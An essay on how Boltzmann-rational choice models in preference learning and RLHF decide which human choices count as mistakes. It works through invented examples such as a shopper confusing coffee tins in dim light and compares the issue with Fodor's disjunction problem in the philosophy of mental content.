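# Boltzmann rationality and the problem of misrepresentation in preference learning

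## Preferences, choices and the possibility of error

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. The people may be shoppers, readers of a news feed, or paid workers who compare two answers from a chatbot. This inference requires a rule that connects wants to choices. A very common one is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, under which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its utility. Roughly, people usually choose what they like best and occasionally, by chance, choose something else. Adopting this rule means deciding that some choices express a preference and others are mistakes.

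Philosophers of mind and language face a similar problem, and in both fields the hard part is finding the fact that makes something a mistake. Someone who sees a cow on a dark night may think "horse". A theory of what thoughts are about has to explain why this is a wrong thought about a horse rather than a correct thought about some broader class that includes horses and badly lit cows.

### Utility and the evidence for it

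Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an option. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial for engineers, derive it from a preference relation. They assume that the relation is complete, so that a person can rank any two options, and transitive, so that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. A utility function then gives every option a number, and one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. Machine learning researchers usually call this number a reward. It does not measure pleasure, and the person need not be trying to maximize it. As long as only the ranking matters, assigning 3, 2 and 1 to tea, coffee and water represents the same preferences as assigning them 50, 7 and 1.

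Evidence about utility comes mostly from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options, and demonstrations, in which the person does the task herself. Zeng and colleagues illustrate both with a student who asks a chatbot how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite model reply with an apology and a new deadline. In the comparison, that reply is set beside a brusque one, which advises the student to say he was busy and let the professor deal with it, and the polite one is marked as better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also lists ratings, where people label a piece of behaviour "good", "okay" or "bad", and mentions the common complaint that demonstrations take time and are hard to give.

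Inverse reinforcement learning is preference learning from sequences of actions, such as a route through a town. Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that it is extremely difficult to write a reward for "grasp this object safely" or "always speak politely" that a machine could never maximise in an unintended way. They suggest learning the reward from people who already do the task well, which might avoid this problem.

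Researchers can treat demonstrations and comparisons alike, even though they look like very different data. Zeng and colleagues count both the expert's written reply and the labeller's verdict as human choices. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends the idea to a person who presses a robot's emergency stop, treating this as a choice of the halted robot over the robot that carries on. When every piece of evidence is treated as a choice from a set of options, any piece could mislead in the same way, because the person may not have chosen what she preferred.

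### Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

People do not always take the option with the highest utility. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the same person in the same situation will do different things on different occasions. Someone therefore has to give the learner a looser link between preference and choice, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. They report that most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning use one of three behavioural models, including Boltzmann rationality, and that all three essentially assume that people do what is best for them, with some noise. They also expect such models to be wrong in most real situations, because the true relation between what people want and what they do is far more complicated.

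More data cannot replace the assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and limits as well as her good sense. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour regardless.

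A man orders tea every morning. He may like tea best and have a planner that picks the best drink, like it least and have a planner that picks the worst, or have no preference and a planner that always orders tea. All three accounts predict the same orders. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and even that is not enough to determine which such account is correct.

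Nobody believes the second account of the tea drinker, but we reject it because of assumptions we already hold, not because of anything in his orders. Its implausibility is therefore no reason to dismiss the theorem. Köszegi and Rabin (2008) make a related point in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* about economics, where the traditional method is to infer a person's welfare from her choices. Suppose a woman always chooses cake over a painful death. It remains logically possible that she would most like a painful death imposed on her without her having any say, because that can never be one of the options she chooses from. Even a theory on which people never err needs an assumption to exclude this possibility, and none of her choices can test that assumption.

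Köszegi and Rabin find the example encouraging. They argue that if every theory needs such assumptions anyway, economists may as well adopt reasonable ones that let them detect mistakes and preferences together. Systems that learn preferences from human choices need such assumptions too, although it is not yet clear what counts as reasonable.

### Slips, false beliefs and biases

Here, a person makes a mistake when they choose one option even though they prefer another available one. A man who prefers to spend his wages on scratch cards, and does so, may be living foolishly, but he has not made a mistake in this sense.

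Some mistakes are random slips, such as pressing the wrong button or losing attention for a second. Because slips follow no pattern, over many choices a person will still choose the preferred option most often, and a learner that treats errors as noise will infer the person's preferences well enough.

Other mistakes come from false beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, imagine someone walking through a small town to find a place to eat, who takes an oddly long route to a vegetarian cafe. The town also has a noodle shop, which is closed that day. If she thought it was open, the odd route may show that she wanted noodles. If she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence about whether she likes noodles. The conclusions her route supports about her tastes therefore depend on what she believed when she took it.

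Köszegi and Rabin give a sharper example. Someone has watched a fair coin come up heads several times and now bets on tails, although a correct bet on tails pays a dollar with probability 0.45 and a correct bet on heads pays a dollar with probability 0.55. She may think that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy, or she may enjoy betting on change enough to accept a lower expected payoff. Köszegi and Rabin call the second kind of preference "wacky", and they support the first explanation with another example. Suppose that after six heads she wants blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she wants the reverse. An observer who assumes the fallacy can conclude that she prefers blueberries, because she keeps attaching them to the side she thinks is more likely, but an observer who assumes a taste for betting on change can't infer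 which berries she prefers. Assuming a mistake therefore lets the observer learn more from her other choices, which is a reason to accept that explanation, though not a proof.

Beliefs can also shape preferences themselves. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and correcting those theories changes what they want. It is less clear that students who still held the inaccurate theories chose wrongly. They chose well by the preferences they had at the time, and wrongly only by the preferences they would have had with better information.

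A systematic bias can lead someone to act against her own preferences even when she has no false beliefs. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. She knows what cigarettes are and what they do. Because she keeps smoking, a learner that allows only for random noise in her choices will infer that she prefers to smoke. It may predict her smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what she values.

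The sources of error overlap in practice. The gambler's fallacy is a false belief, but someone who holds it errs whenever a coin shows a run, so her errors repeat as reliably as the smoker's. A systematic mistake is one that a person makes more often than not in a given kind of situation, and both false beliefs and biases can produce it. These are the mistakes that cause trouble for preference learning, because their frequency doesn't distinguish them from preferences.

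Researchers also cannot simply check which choices were mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that to measure how well a method recovers people's utilities, an experimenter would already need to know the true utilities. The experimenter would have to infer these from behaviour or from what people say, using some assumption about how people err, and would never notice if that assumption were wrong. The study therefore uses simulated people. The programmer specifies their utilities first and then adds the irrationality, so whether a given choice was a mistake has a definite answer. Nobody has specified the utilities of an actual shopper, which raises the question of what would make the shopper's choice a mistake.

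### Content and misrepresentation

Philosophers ask a parallel question about thoughts. The content of a thought, word or other representation is what it is about, and content determines when the representation is correct. The belief that today is sunny is correct only on sunny days. Misrepresentation is applying a representation to something outside its content, as when someone sees a fox in poor light and thinks "dog".

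Some things carry information but cannot misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the spots on a child, Colleen, with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles". In one sense the spots mean measles, but in that sense they cannot be wrong, because if she does not have measles, they never meant it. The sentence, like a thought, can be false and still mean what it does. The same encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that many philosophers go further and hold that nothing is a representation unless it can get things wrong.

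A naturalistic theory of content is an attempt to explain what gives a thought its content using only the kinds of fact that the natural sciences deal in. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, states the usual requirement that the theory connect content to properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative. Excluding semantic properties keeps the theory from explaining meaning in terms of meaning, truth or aboutness. A non-normative fact can be stated without saying what anyone ought to do, has reason to do or would be rational to do. Examples include the fact that dogs usually set off a certain pattern of firing in someone's brain, and the facts of that brain's evolutionary history.

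Suppose a theorist proposes that a pattern of neural firing is about dogs because dogs cause it, but foxes seen in poor light cause it too. The theorist can't call the response to a fox an error on the grounds that the pattern means *dog*, because the theory is supposed to establish that meaning. The theorist needs a non-semantic way to separate the causes that fix content from the others, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

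The builder of a preference learner faces a similar problem. The learner's evidence is a person's behaviour, and some of that behaviour is mistaken. If every choice counted as correct, choices could never misrepresent preferences, and a preference would be only a summary of what the person does. To do better than copy her, the learner needs a standard that counts some of her choices as mistakes. It can't take that standard from her preferences, because it has yet to infer them.

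The parallel is imperfect because a thought is correct or incorrect about the world, whereas a choice is an act and can be mistaken only relative to the chooser's own ranking of the options. Engineers can also adopt an assumption because it works, and many would be satisfied with that reason. But the smoker example shows that an assumption must do more than predict behaviour to count as working, so the question of what standard to judge choices by remains.

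### The shopper and the two tins

In an invented example, a shopper wants decaffeinated coffee, and her shop sells a decaf tin and a regular tin. She can tell them apart in good light, but they look alike in dim light. Over 100 trips in each kind of light, she chooses as follows.

| | Decaf tin | Regular tin |
|---|---|---|
| Good light | 95 | 5 |
| Dim light | 20 | 80 |

The 5 regular tins she takes in good light look like slips. The 80 she takes in dim light are a systematic error, since she picks the wrong tin there four times as often as the right one. If she simply couldn't tell the tins apart and picked blindly, one would expect a figure near 50. Perhaps the regular tins stand where her hand goes first, and presumably she falsely believes she is holding decaf.

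All this assumes that she wants decaf, but the table does not record what she wants. She may instead prefer decaf in good light and regular coffee in dim light. That reading makes her look more competent, because it implies 25 mistakes in 200 trips, compared with 85 if she always wants decaf. Her total choices do not settle which reading is right either, because they depend on how often she shops in each light. With equal numbers of trips in each, she takes decaf 115 times in 200. If two thirds of her trips were in dim light, she would take regular coffee 55 per cent of the time.

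A natural objection is that she can hardly be acting on a taste for regular coffee when she can't see which tin is which. This seems right, but it relies on a fact about what she can tell apart, which is not in the counts, and on the idea that such facts bear on what she prefers. It also doesn't rule out odder preferences that require no such ability, like a preference in dim light for whichever tin is nearest. Most people would say without hesitation that she wants decaf and keeps getting it wrong. What about her, her history or her surroundings makes the 80 dim-light choices mistakes rather than the expression of a second preference?

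## How the Boltzmann model decides which choices are errors

The Boltzmann model answers the question about the shopper by treating whatever a person chooses most often in a given kind of situation as what she prefers there, and her other choices in that situation as mistakes. Researchers rarely state this as a principle about error, but it follows from the formula. It gives odd results when the learner fails to record something that affects the choice, such as the light in the shop.

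### The formula and its inversion

Let u(a) stand for the utility of option a. The model gives the probability that a person chooses a as

P(a) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ_b exp(β u(b))

The sum runs over every available option, including a, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, is described in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) as a coefficient for how rational the person is. When β is zero, all the exponentials equal one and she picks at random. As β grows, the option with the highest utility gets almost all the probability.

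With only two options, dividing through by the top line leaves

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (u(a) − u(b))))

This is the logistic function of β times the gap between the two utilities. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both utilities changes nothing. The two-option form is usually called the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 statistics paper.

A learner uses the formula in reverse, looking for the utilities that would make the observed choices most likely. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee on 73 mornings out of 100. If the model gives tea a probability p each morning, the probability of the whole record is p^73 × (1 − p)^27, which is largest when p is 0.73. Solving the logistic formula for the gap then gives

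β × (u(tea) − u(coffee)) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1

So the fit converts the ratio of the two counts into a gap in utility. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain that minimizing the cross-entropy loss, a standard training target in machine learning, is equivalent to finding the most likely utilities. Jeon and colleagues also give a Bayesian version, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible utility function by the likelihood of the choices, so a strong prior can outweigh a few observations.

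The same method works with more than two options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what it calls the averaging strategy, in which the learner picks the reward function whose Boltzmann probabilities equal the frequencies of the person's choices so far. The only information the learner needs about the person is those frequencies and a value for β.

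### From Luce to language models

The psychologist Duncan Luce published a general version of the rule in 1959. According to an account of his career in Decision Science News, the rule gives every option a positive strength, and the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Writing each strength as exp(β u) gives the Boltzmann formula. Under the ratio rule, the odds of choosing tea over coffee stay the same whatever else is on the menu, because the sum cancels when one probability is divided by the other. A strength only summarises how readily a person picks an option, and the ratio rule alone doesn't classify any choice as a mistake.

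Economists derived the formula differently, from random-utility models, in which each option's utility includes a random term and the person chooses the option with the highest total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites Daniel McFadden's 1973 work for this version.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) applied the exponential form to whole sequences of actions. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn how the drivers traded off things like road type, speed and turns. Many probability distributions over routes would match the drivers' average use of each kind of road, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further preferences between routes. This distribution gives each route a probability proportional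 to the exponential of its reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called a successor to this method the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

Psychologists have used the formula to describe how people interpret each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people a dot moving through a maze and asked which of three marked places it was heading for. They modelled these judgments by assuming that the dot plans its route with Boltzmann noise and using Bayes' rule to infer its goal.

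Jeon and colleagues extended the formula further, to almost any behaviour that an observer can treat as a choice from a set of options. For example, a pair of shoes lined up by the front door is evidence of somebody's preferences, because the shoes could have been left in a heap. Jeon and colleagues also justified the exponential form with an assumption about the chooser. If an observer assumes only that a person's choices are on average within some margin of the best option, the formula follows, and a wider margin means a lower β.

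Comparison-based training of language models still relies on the two-option form, the Bradley-Terry model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) calls it the dominant model for their safety training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey, lists Bradley-Terry as the preference model behind this method and several of its rivals. One rival, direct preference optimization, uses the same formula but expresses rewards through the language model's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model. Some other methods in the survey use different assumptions, including one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

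### Why the more frequent choice counts as preferred

For any two options a and b available in the same situation, the formula gives both probabilities the same denominator, so P(a) is greater than P(b) exactly when exp(β u(a)) is greater than exp(β u(b)). Because the exponential function is increasing and β is positive, this happens exactly when u(a) is greater than u(b). The option a person is more likely to choose is therefore the one she prefers.

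A person who fits the model therefore never makes a systematic mistake in a fixed situation. To do so, she would have to choose some inferior option more often than not, making it more probable than the best one, which the proof has just ruled out.

With more than two options, though, mistakes can add up to a majority of choices. Suppose one dish on a menu has utility 1, nine others have utility 0, and β is 1. The diner orders her favourite only 23 per cent of the time. A learner can still identify it, because her errors are spread over the nine other dishes and she orders each of those less often.

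Mistakes also become rarer as the utility gap grows. With two options, the error rate depends only on β times the gap.

| β × gap | Share of choices that go to the worse option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (the options are equally good, so neither is a mistake) |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | under 1% |

Freedman thinks this pattern probably explains why the formula has been so successful, since people do make mistakes more often when two options are close in value. But the same pattern makes the formula a poor description of harmful habits. For a fixed β, the more a person would lose by choosing wrongly, the less often the model predicts she will do it, so it can't account for a daily smoker who wishes to quit.

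*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to noisy-rationality models because people depart from their best option in systematic ways that random noise cannot account for. For example, they misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

False beliefs also cause problems for preference learning unless they fade. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a person who is still learning what she likes and who chooses by the Boltzmann rule from her current estimates. Their proof that the averaging strategy works in this case assumes that her estimates approach the truth quickly enough for the running total of her estimation errors to grow more slowly than the number of choices she makes. A film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers could satisfy this condition, but the shopper who keeps mistaking one tin for the other would not,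 and a longer record of her purchases would not help.

### What the mistakes reveal, and what they leave open

Mistakes are the only evidence a learner using this model has about how strong a preference is. Someone who always takes tea reveals that she prefers it, but not by how much. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with the limiting case of very large β, where the learner can infer from each choice only that the chosen option is at least as good as the others. In a related result, Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare short clips of behaviour by total reward and never err, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour.

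Even when a person makes mistakes, we can infer only the product of β and the utility gap from her choices. The tea drinker's 73 mornings imply a product of about 1. She may have a mild preference and choose carefully (a gap of 0.5 and a β of 2), or have a strong preference and choose carelessly (a gap of 2 and a β of 0.5). Knox and colleagues note that changing the scale of the rewards has the same effect as changing the amount of noise, so they mostly omit the noise setting. Freedman sets β to 1 when fitting people's comparisons. This is harmless for one person with a constant β, because rescaling never changes which option has the higher utility, and so never changes which choices are mistakes. It matters more when a learner compares two people, because an apparent difference in how much they care may be only a difference in how carefully they choose.

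Changing the sign of β is more serious. The formula depends only on the product βu, so reversing the signs of both β and every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The tea drinker could then be someone who prefers coffee but tends to order what she likes less, which would make her 73 cups of tea systematic mistakes. This ambiguity is a special case of the general theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from her planner. Researchers exclude the second reading in advance by restricting β to zero and above, as both Freedman and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do. The restriction is hard to object to in practice, but the proof that people prefer what they choose most often depends on it. With a negative β, the same proof shows that a person prefers the option she chooses least often.

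### The shopper again

The shopper bought decaf on 95 of 100 trips in good light and on 20 of 100 in dim light. Suppose a learner's data include which tin she buys but not the light. If half her trips are in dim light, she buys decaf 57.5 per cent of the time, and the fitted value of β times the gap is ln(57.5/42.5), or about 0.30 in favour of decaf. The fitted model therefore ranks decaf above regular and classifies every regular tin she bought as a mistake.

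Now suppose that three quarters of her trips take place in dim light, perhaps because it is winter, and nothing else about her changes. She buys decaf 38.75 per cent of the time, and the fitted value falls to about −0.46. The learner now infers that she prefers regular coffee. Over 400 trips, it counts all 155 of her decaf purchases as mistakes, including 95 she made in good light, when she could see what she was buying.

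| Share of trips in dim light | Decaf purchases | Fitted β × gap | Tin that counts as the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | +2.94 | Regular |
| 50% | 57.5% | +0.30 | Regular |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 75% | 38.75% | −0.46 | Decaf |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 | Decaf |

The model reverses which choices it classes as errors when 60 per cent of the trips are in dim light, because her purchases then divide evenly. So which of her choices count as mistakes depends on where and when somebody observed her. This seems clearly wrong, because whether she made a mistake on a particular Tuesday shouldn't depend on how many other trips she made in dim light.

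If the learner also records the light, it can fit one gap for good light, +2.94, and another for dim light, −1.39. It then predicts her purchases much better than before, but it ascribes two preferences to her, one for each kind of light. It counts the 80 regular tins she bought in dim light as correct choices and the 20 tins of decaf as errors. Most people would say that the regular tins were the errors. The learner gave that answer when it ignored the light, provided she did enough of her shopping in good light, but it can't give that answer once the light is recorded.

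The formula can't fit the data if the model records the light but holds her preference the same in both conditions. If she prefers decaf and β is positive, the formula predicts that she buys decaf more than half the time in any light. Even if β falls to zero in the dark, the formula predicts only an even split. To explain 80 regular tins as mistakes, the model would need a source of error that pushes her towards regular.

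Dong and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem in the training of language models. A reward model can only give two responses different scores if its internal representation distinguishes them. Where the representation merges several cases, the model can at best fit the average of people's preferences across them, weighted by how often each case occurs. They prove that a richer representation reduces the loss from merging. However, it can also expose inconsistent preferences that no single set of scores can fit, so the best amount of detail varies from one dataset to another. They measure success by how well the scores predict comparisons, which is not enough to identify mistakes. In the shopper example, the more detailed model predicts better but misses the 80 errors.

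### When a frequent choice can still count as an error

The proof that people prefer the option they choose most often assumes that they follow the formula. Real people may not, and a learner that fits the formula to their behaviour picks the best match among the utility functions it can consider. When that set is restricted, the best match can disagree with the majority of someone's choices.

The restriction may be as simple as requiring each option to have one fixed utility. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, coffee over juice 80 per cent of the time, and juice over tea 60 per cent of the time, with equally many comparisons of each kind. These preferences form a cycle, so no three fixed utilities can reproduce them. The best fit ranks tea first, coffee second and juice last, and predicts that she will choose tea over juice about 63 per cent of the time. She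 actually chooses juice in most of those comparisons, so the learner has to treat her usual choice as a mistake. Dong and colleagues use a more symmetrical cycle, in which each option beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons, to show that no reward function can fit all the comparisons at once.

In sequential tasks the restrictions are usually much tighter. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and gave each count a single weight for the whole city. At the best fit, the model's average for every count matches the drivers' average, but the model need not match what drivers do at any particular junction. If most drivers at one junction turn off a fast road onto a slow one, the model can still give the fast road a higher probability, because the weights come from thousands of trips elsewhere and one junction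 hardly affects them. The drivers' usual turn then counts as an error.

This conclusion may well be right. It is right if a misleading sign sends the drivers onto the slow road, because they are then making a systematic mistake, but it is wrong if they are avoiding a deep pothole that the 22 counts leave out. The fit is the same in both cases, because the learner has no information about signs or potholes. A restricted class can separate frequent mistakes from preferences only if whoever chose the restriction was right about what drivers care about.

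Baker and colleagues illustrate how much depends on this choice by imagining a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. If the observer's model allows her only one fixed destination, the only explanation is that she has a low β and is moving erratically. A second model allows her goal to change, so she may have changed her mind. A third allows intermediate goals, so she may have gone to post a letter. All three use the same formula with the same β parameter. In their first experiment, 16 people judged where a moving dot was going, and the model with changeable goals matched their answers best. This is evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are correct.

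Other decisions made before fitting also affect which choices count as errors. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The usual method adds up the rewards within each clip, which makes the first clip better because nothing bad has happened in it yet. Preferring the second clip therefore counts as a mistake. Knox and colleagues propose measuring how far each clip departs from the best available driving, which makes the second clip better and a preference for it correct. In a simple grid-world task, their measure predicted real preferences better than summed rewards did.

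Which choices the model counts as errors also depends on what it treats as a single choice. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. If a driver makes a separate Boltzmann choice at each junction, he takes the third route half the time and each of the overlapping routes a quarter of the time. A learner that uses the same model would infer from these frequencies that he has no preference. A learner that treats each complete route as one option would infer that he prefers the third route and errs on half his trips. Even if one of the overlapping routes were slightly better than the other two routes, a driver who chooses at each junction would still take the third route most often.

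Researchers also have to decide which options were available and which behaviour to include. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody observes the set of options directly, the learner may get it wrong. If a shopper buys regular coffee because the decaf has sold out, a learner that assumes a full shelf will count her purchase as a choice against decaf. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the taxi trips because they were too short, too noisy or went round in circles too much. This is a reasonable way to clean GPS data, but it means they did some of the sorting before they applied the formula.

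### Noise as error and noise as taste

The formula does not require the less frequent choices to count as mistakes, as they have so far. In the random-utility version, the person's utility for option a on a given occasion is u(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random number drawn afresh each time, and she picks the option with the highest utility on that occasion. If the random numbers are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the difference between any two of them follows a logistic distribution. The probability that she picks a over b is then exactly the two-option formula above, with β equal to one divided by the spread of the random numbers.

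The model leaves open what the random number ε(a) represents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes choice models in which every option has an underlying utility that the person perceives with some noise. On this interpretation, she sometimes misjudges what an option is worth to her and takes the worse one by mistake. But ε(a) could equally be a real variation in what she wants, caused by her mood, the weather or something else that the observer doesn't see. In that case, she always takes the option she prefers at the time, and u(a) is only the part of her preferences that stays constant.

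Recent papers differ in whether they treat the noise in this formula as error. Freedman introduces the noise by saying that human annotators can make mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe Boltzmann rationality as a model of a person's inability to optimize the true reward function. Dong and colleagues write down the random-utility version, give each annotator their own utility function, and don't describe the random term as error. Tan and colleagues list random-utility models as an alternative to Boltzmann rationality. That is correct in general because the noise can follow other distributions, but with Gumbel noise the two models make identical predictions.

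On the first reading, the tea drinker's 27 cups of coffee were mistakes. On the second, she wanted coffee on those 27 mornings. A machine that brings her tea every day would correct her errors if the first reading is right, but would bring her the wrong drink about once every four days if the second is. On the second reading, the shopper made no mistakes at all. She briefly wanted each of the 5 regular tins she bought in good light, and all the others too.

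The same question arises when many people contribute to one dataset. Suppose that 60 out of 100 annotators prefer a detailed answer, 40 prefer a short one, and none of them makes a mistake. A learner that fits a single reward function to all their comparisons will give the detailed answer a reward about 0.41 higher, just as it would if one person preferred that answer and erred 40 per cent of the time. If the developers interpret the noise as error, they are treating 40 people as mistaken about their own preferences. Freedman's proposal avoids this by fitting separate weights for each annotator, so that disagreement between people counts as taste, while inconsistency within one person still counts as error. Raheja and Pochhi report that a language model trained only to maximize such a reward would always give the top-scoring response and ignore the minority's preferences.

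Choice data cannot distinguish the two readings, because both assign the same probability to every possible record of choices. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* shows that choices between two options do not even determine the shape of the noise, since several other distributions produce the same choice probabilities as the Gumbel (which it calls the double exponential). It also shows that only the Gumbel remains possible once people choose among three options. But a third option does not help distinguish the two readings, since a Gumbel-distributed misjudgement and a Gumbel-distributed change of mood still produce the same choice probabilities.

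## Fodor's disjunction problem and its counterpart in preference learning

Once the learner takes the light into account, it counts the shopper's 80 regular tins as correct choices. A simple theory of meaning similarly counts errors as correct, as the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor showed in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). On that theory, a symbol means whatever causes it. If a badly lit cow reliably makes someone think "horse", then badly lit cows become part of what "horse" means. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because the resulting meaning, "horse or badly lit cow", is a disjunction. He was writing about thoughts and did not make the comparison with preference learning.

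### The crude causal theory

Causal theories replaced the older idea that a thought represents whatever it resembles. Fodor gives two reasons why resemblance fails. First, resemblance is symmetric, but a thought can represent a tiger without the tiger representing the thought. Second, a thought about one tiger is not about another, however alike the two are. Causation does better on both counts. It can distinguish two identical tigers, for example, because only one of them left a particular set of tracks.

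Fodor set out the simplest version in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and called it the crude causal theory. *Covariance II*, a book chapter on his work, states the theory in two parts. Each occurrence of a symbol refers to whatever caused that occurrence, and the symbol in general expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it to occur. The symbols are mental, perhaps patterns of neural firing.

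We would ordinarily say that a person's mental symbol "horse" means *horse*. Horses cause the symbol, but cows on dark nights also reliably cause it, because they look like horses to this person in the dark. According to the theory, the symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Since some of the causes are cows, that property is being a horse or a cow on a dark night. A cow on a dark night has that property, so the thought it causes is true. The same reasoning applies to a donkey in fog or anything else that causes the symbol, so on this theory nobody can ever apply it wrongly.

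In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian explains why this problem arises for every example. Applying a symbol falsely means applying it to something outside its extension, the set of things it is true of. The theory puts everything that can cause the symbol inside its extension, so the symbol can never be applied falsely.

*Covariance II* gives two reasons why counting only *reliable* causes does not solve the disjunction problem. That restriction seems to rule out cows as causes of "horse", since most cows cause no such thought. But first, any cause becomes reliable if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, and "cow on a dark night" is already such a description. Second, some errors are reliable without any special description. If someone always takes shrews for mice, shrews cause their "mouse" symbol every time.

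Fodor traces the disjunction problem to a rule he finds built into causal theories, that a symbol should be interpreted as representing whatever it correlates with best. Suppose that horses cause 90 of someone's "horse" thoughts and cows on dark nights cause the other 10. "Horse" fits 90 of the 100 thoughts, and "horse or cow on a dark night" fits them all. The rule therefore picks the disjunction over "horse", as it would over any single animal that didn't cause all the thoughts.

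Something other than a cow can also cause a "cow" thought without being mistaken for a cow. Boghossian points out that the thought that platypuses aren't mammals might prompt the thought that cows are. Similarly, a woman who buys regular coffee for her neighbour has made no mistake, but her purchase doesn't reveal a taste for regular coffee.

The problem came out of Fred Dretske's earlier attempt to build meaning from information. In his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is exactly 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading guarantees some petrol. False information is therefore impossible, but false beliefs are common, and Dretske tried to make room for them by letting a learning period fix what a symbol means.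 Fodor rejected this proposal and later offered his own, refined in *A Theory of Content* (1990), which makes some causes of a symbol depend on others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) still treats the problem as one that any theory of representation, including one for machine learning, must address.

### How the shopper's mistake becomes a taste

A reward function assigns utilities on the basis of features, the recorded facts about an option and its circumstances. Suppose a designer wants the shopper's reward function to take the light into account. Adding a number for brightness won't do it. On any given trip the brightness is the same for both tins, so it adds the same amount to both utilities and cancels out of the gap. The designer has to let the value of decaf itself vary with the light:

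u(decaf) − u(regular) = w₁ + w₂ d

Here d is 0 in good light and 1 in dim light, and the learner fits the weights w₁ and w₂. With β set to 1, the gaps already fitted for good and dim light give a w₁ of about 2.94 and a w₁ + w₂ of about −1.39, so w₂ is about −4.33.

The inferred preference, decaf in good light and regular in dim light, has the same form as "horse or cow on a dark night".

| | Thinking "horse" | Buying coffee |
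|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description | She means *horse* and misapplies it to a cow in the dark | She wants decaf and takes the wrong tin in dim light |
| Description that fits the record best | She means *horse or cow on a dark night* | She wants decaf in good light and regular in dim light |
| What was an error is now | A true thought | A correct choice |

The reason is also similar. Fodor's causal theorist looks for the meaning that correlates best with the symbol, and the learner selects the utilities that make the purchases most probable. With 100 trips in each light, the whole record is more than 10²⁸ times as probable under a preference that varies with the light as under a single fixed one. More trips of the same kind would only increase this ratio.

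The weight of −4.33 measures the whole change in her buying when the light is dim. In the story, dim light changes how well she can see, but the model can adjust only utilities, so it records this as a change in what she wants. A different model could keep her taste for decaf at 2.94 in any light, treat the −4.33 as an error caused by dim light, and fit her purchases exactly as well.

### Too few features or too many

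The designer might leave light out of the features, but then the verdict reverses once more than 60 per cent of her trips are in dim light. The designer therefore faces a dilemma, because using few features makes the verdict depend on how the data were collected, and using many makes systematic mistakes count as preferences.

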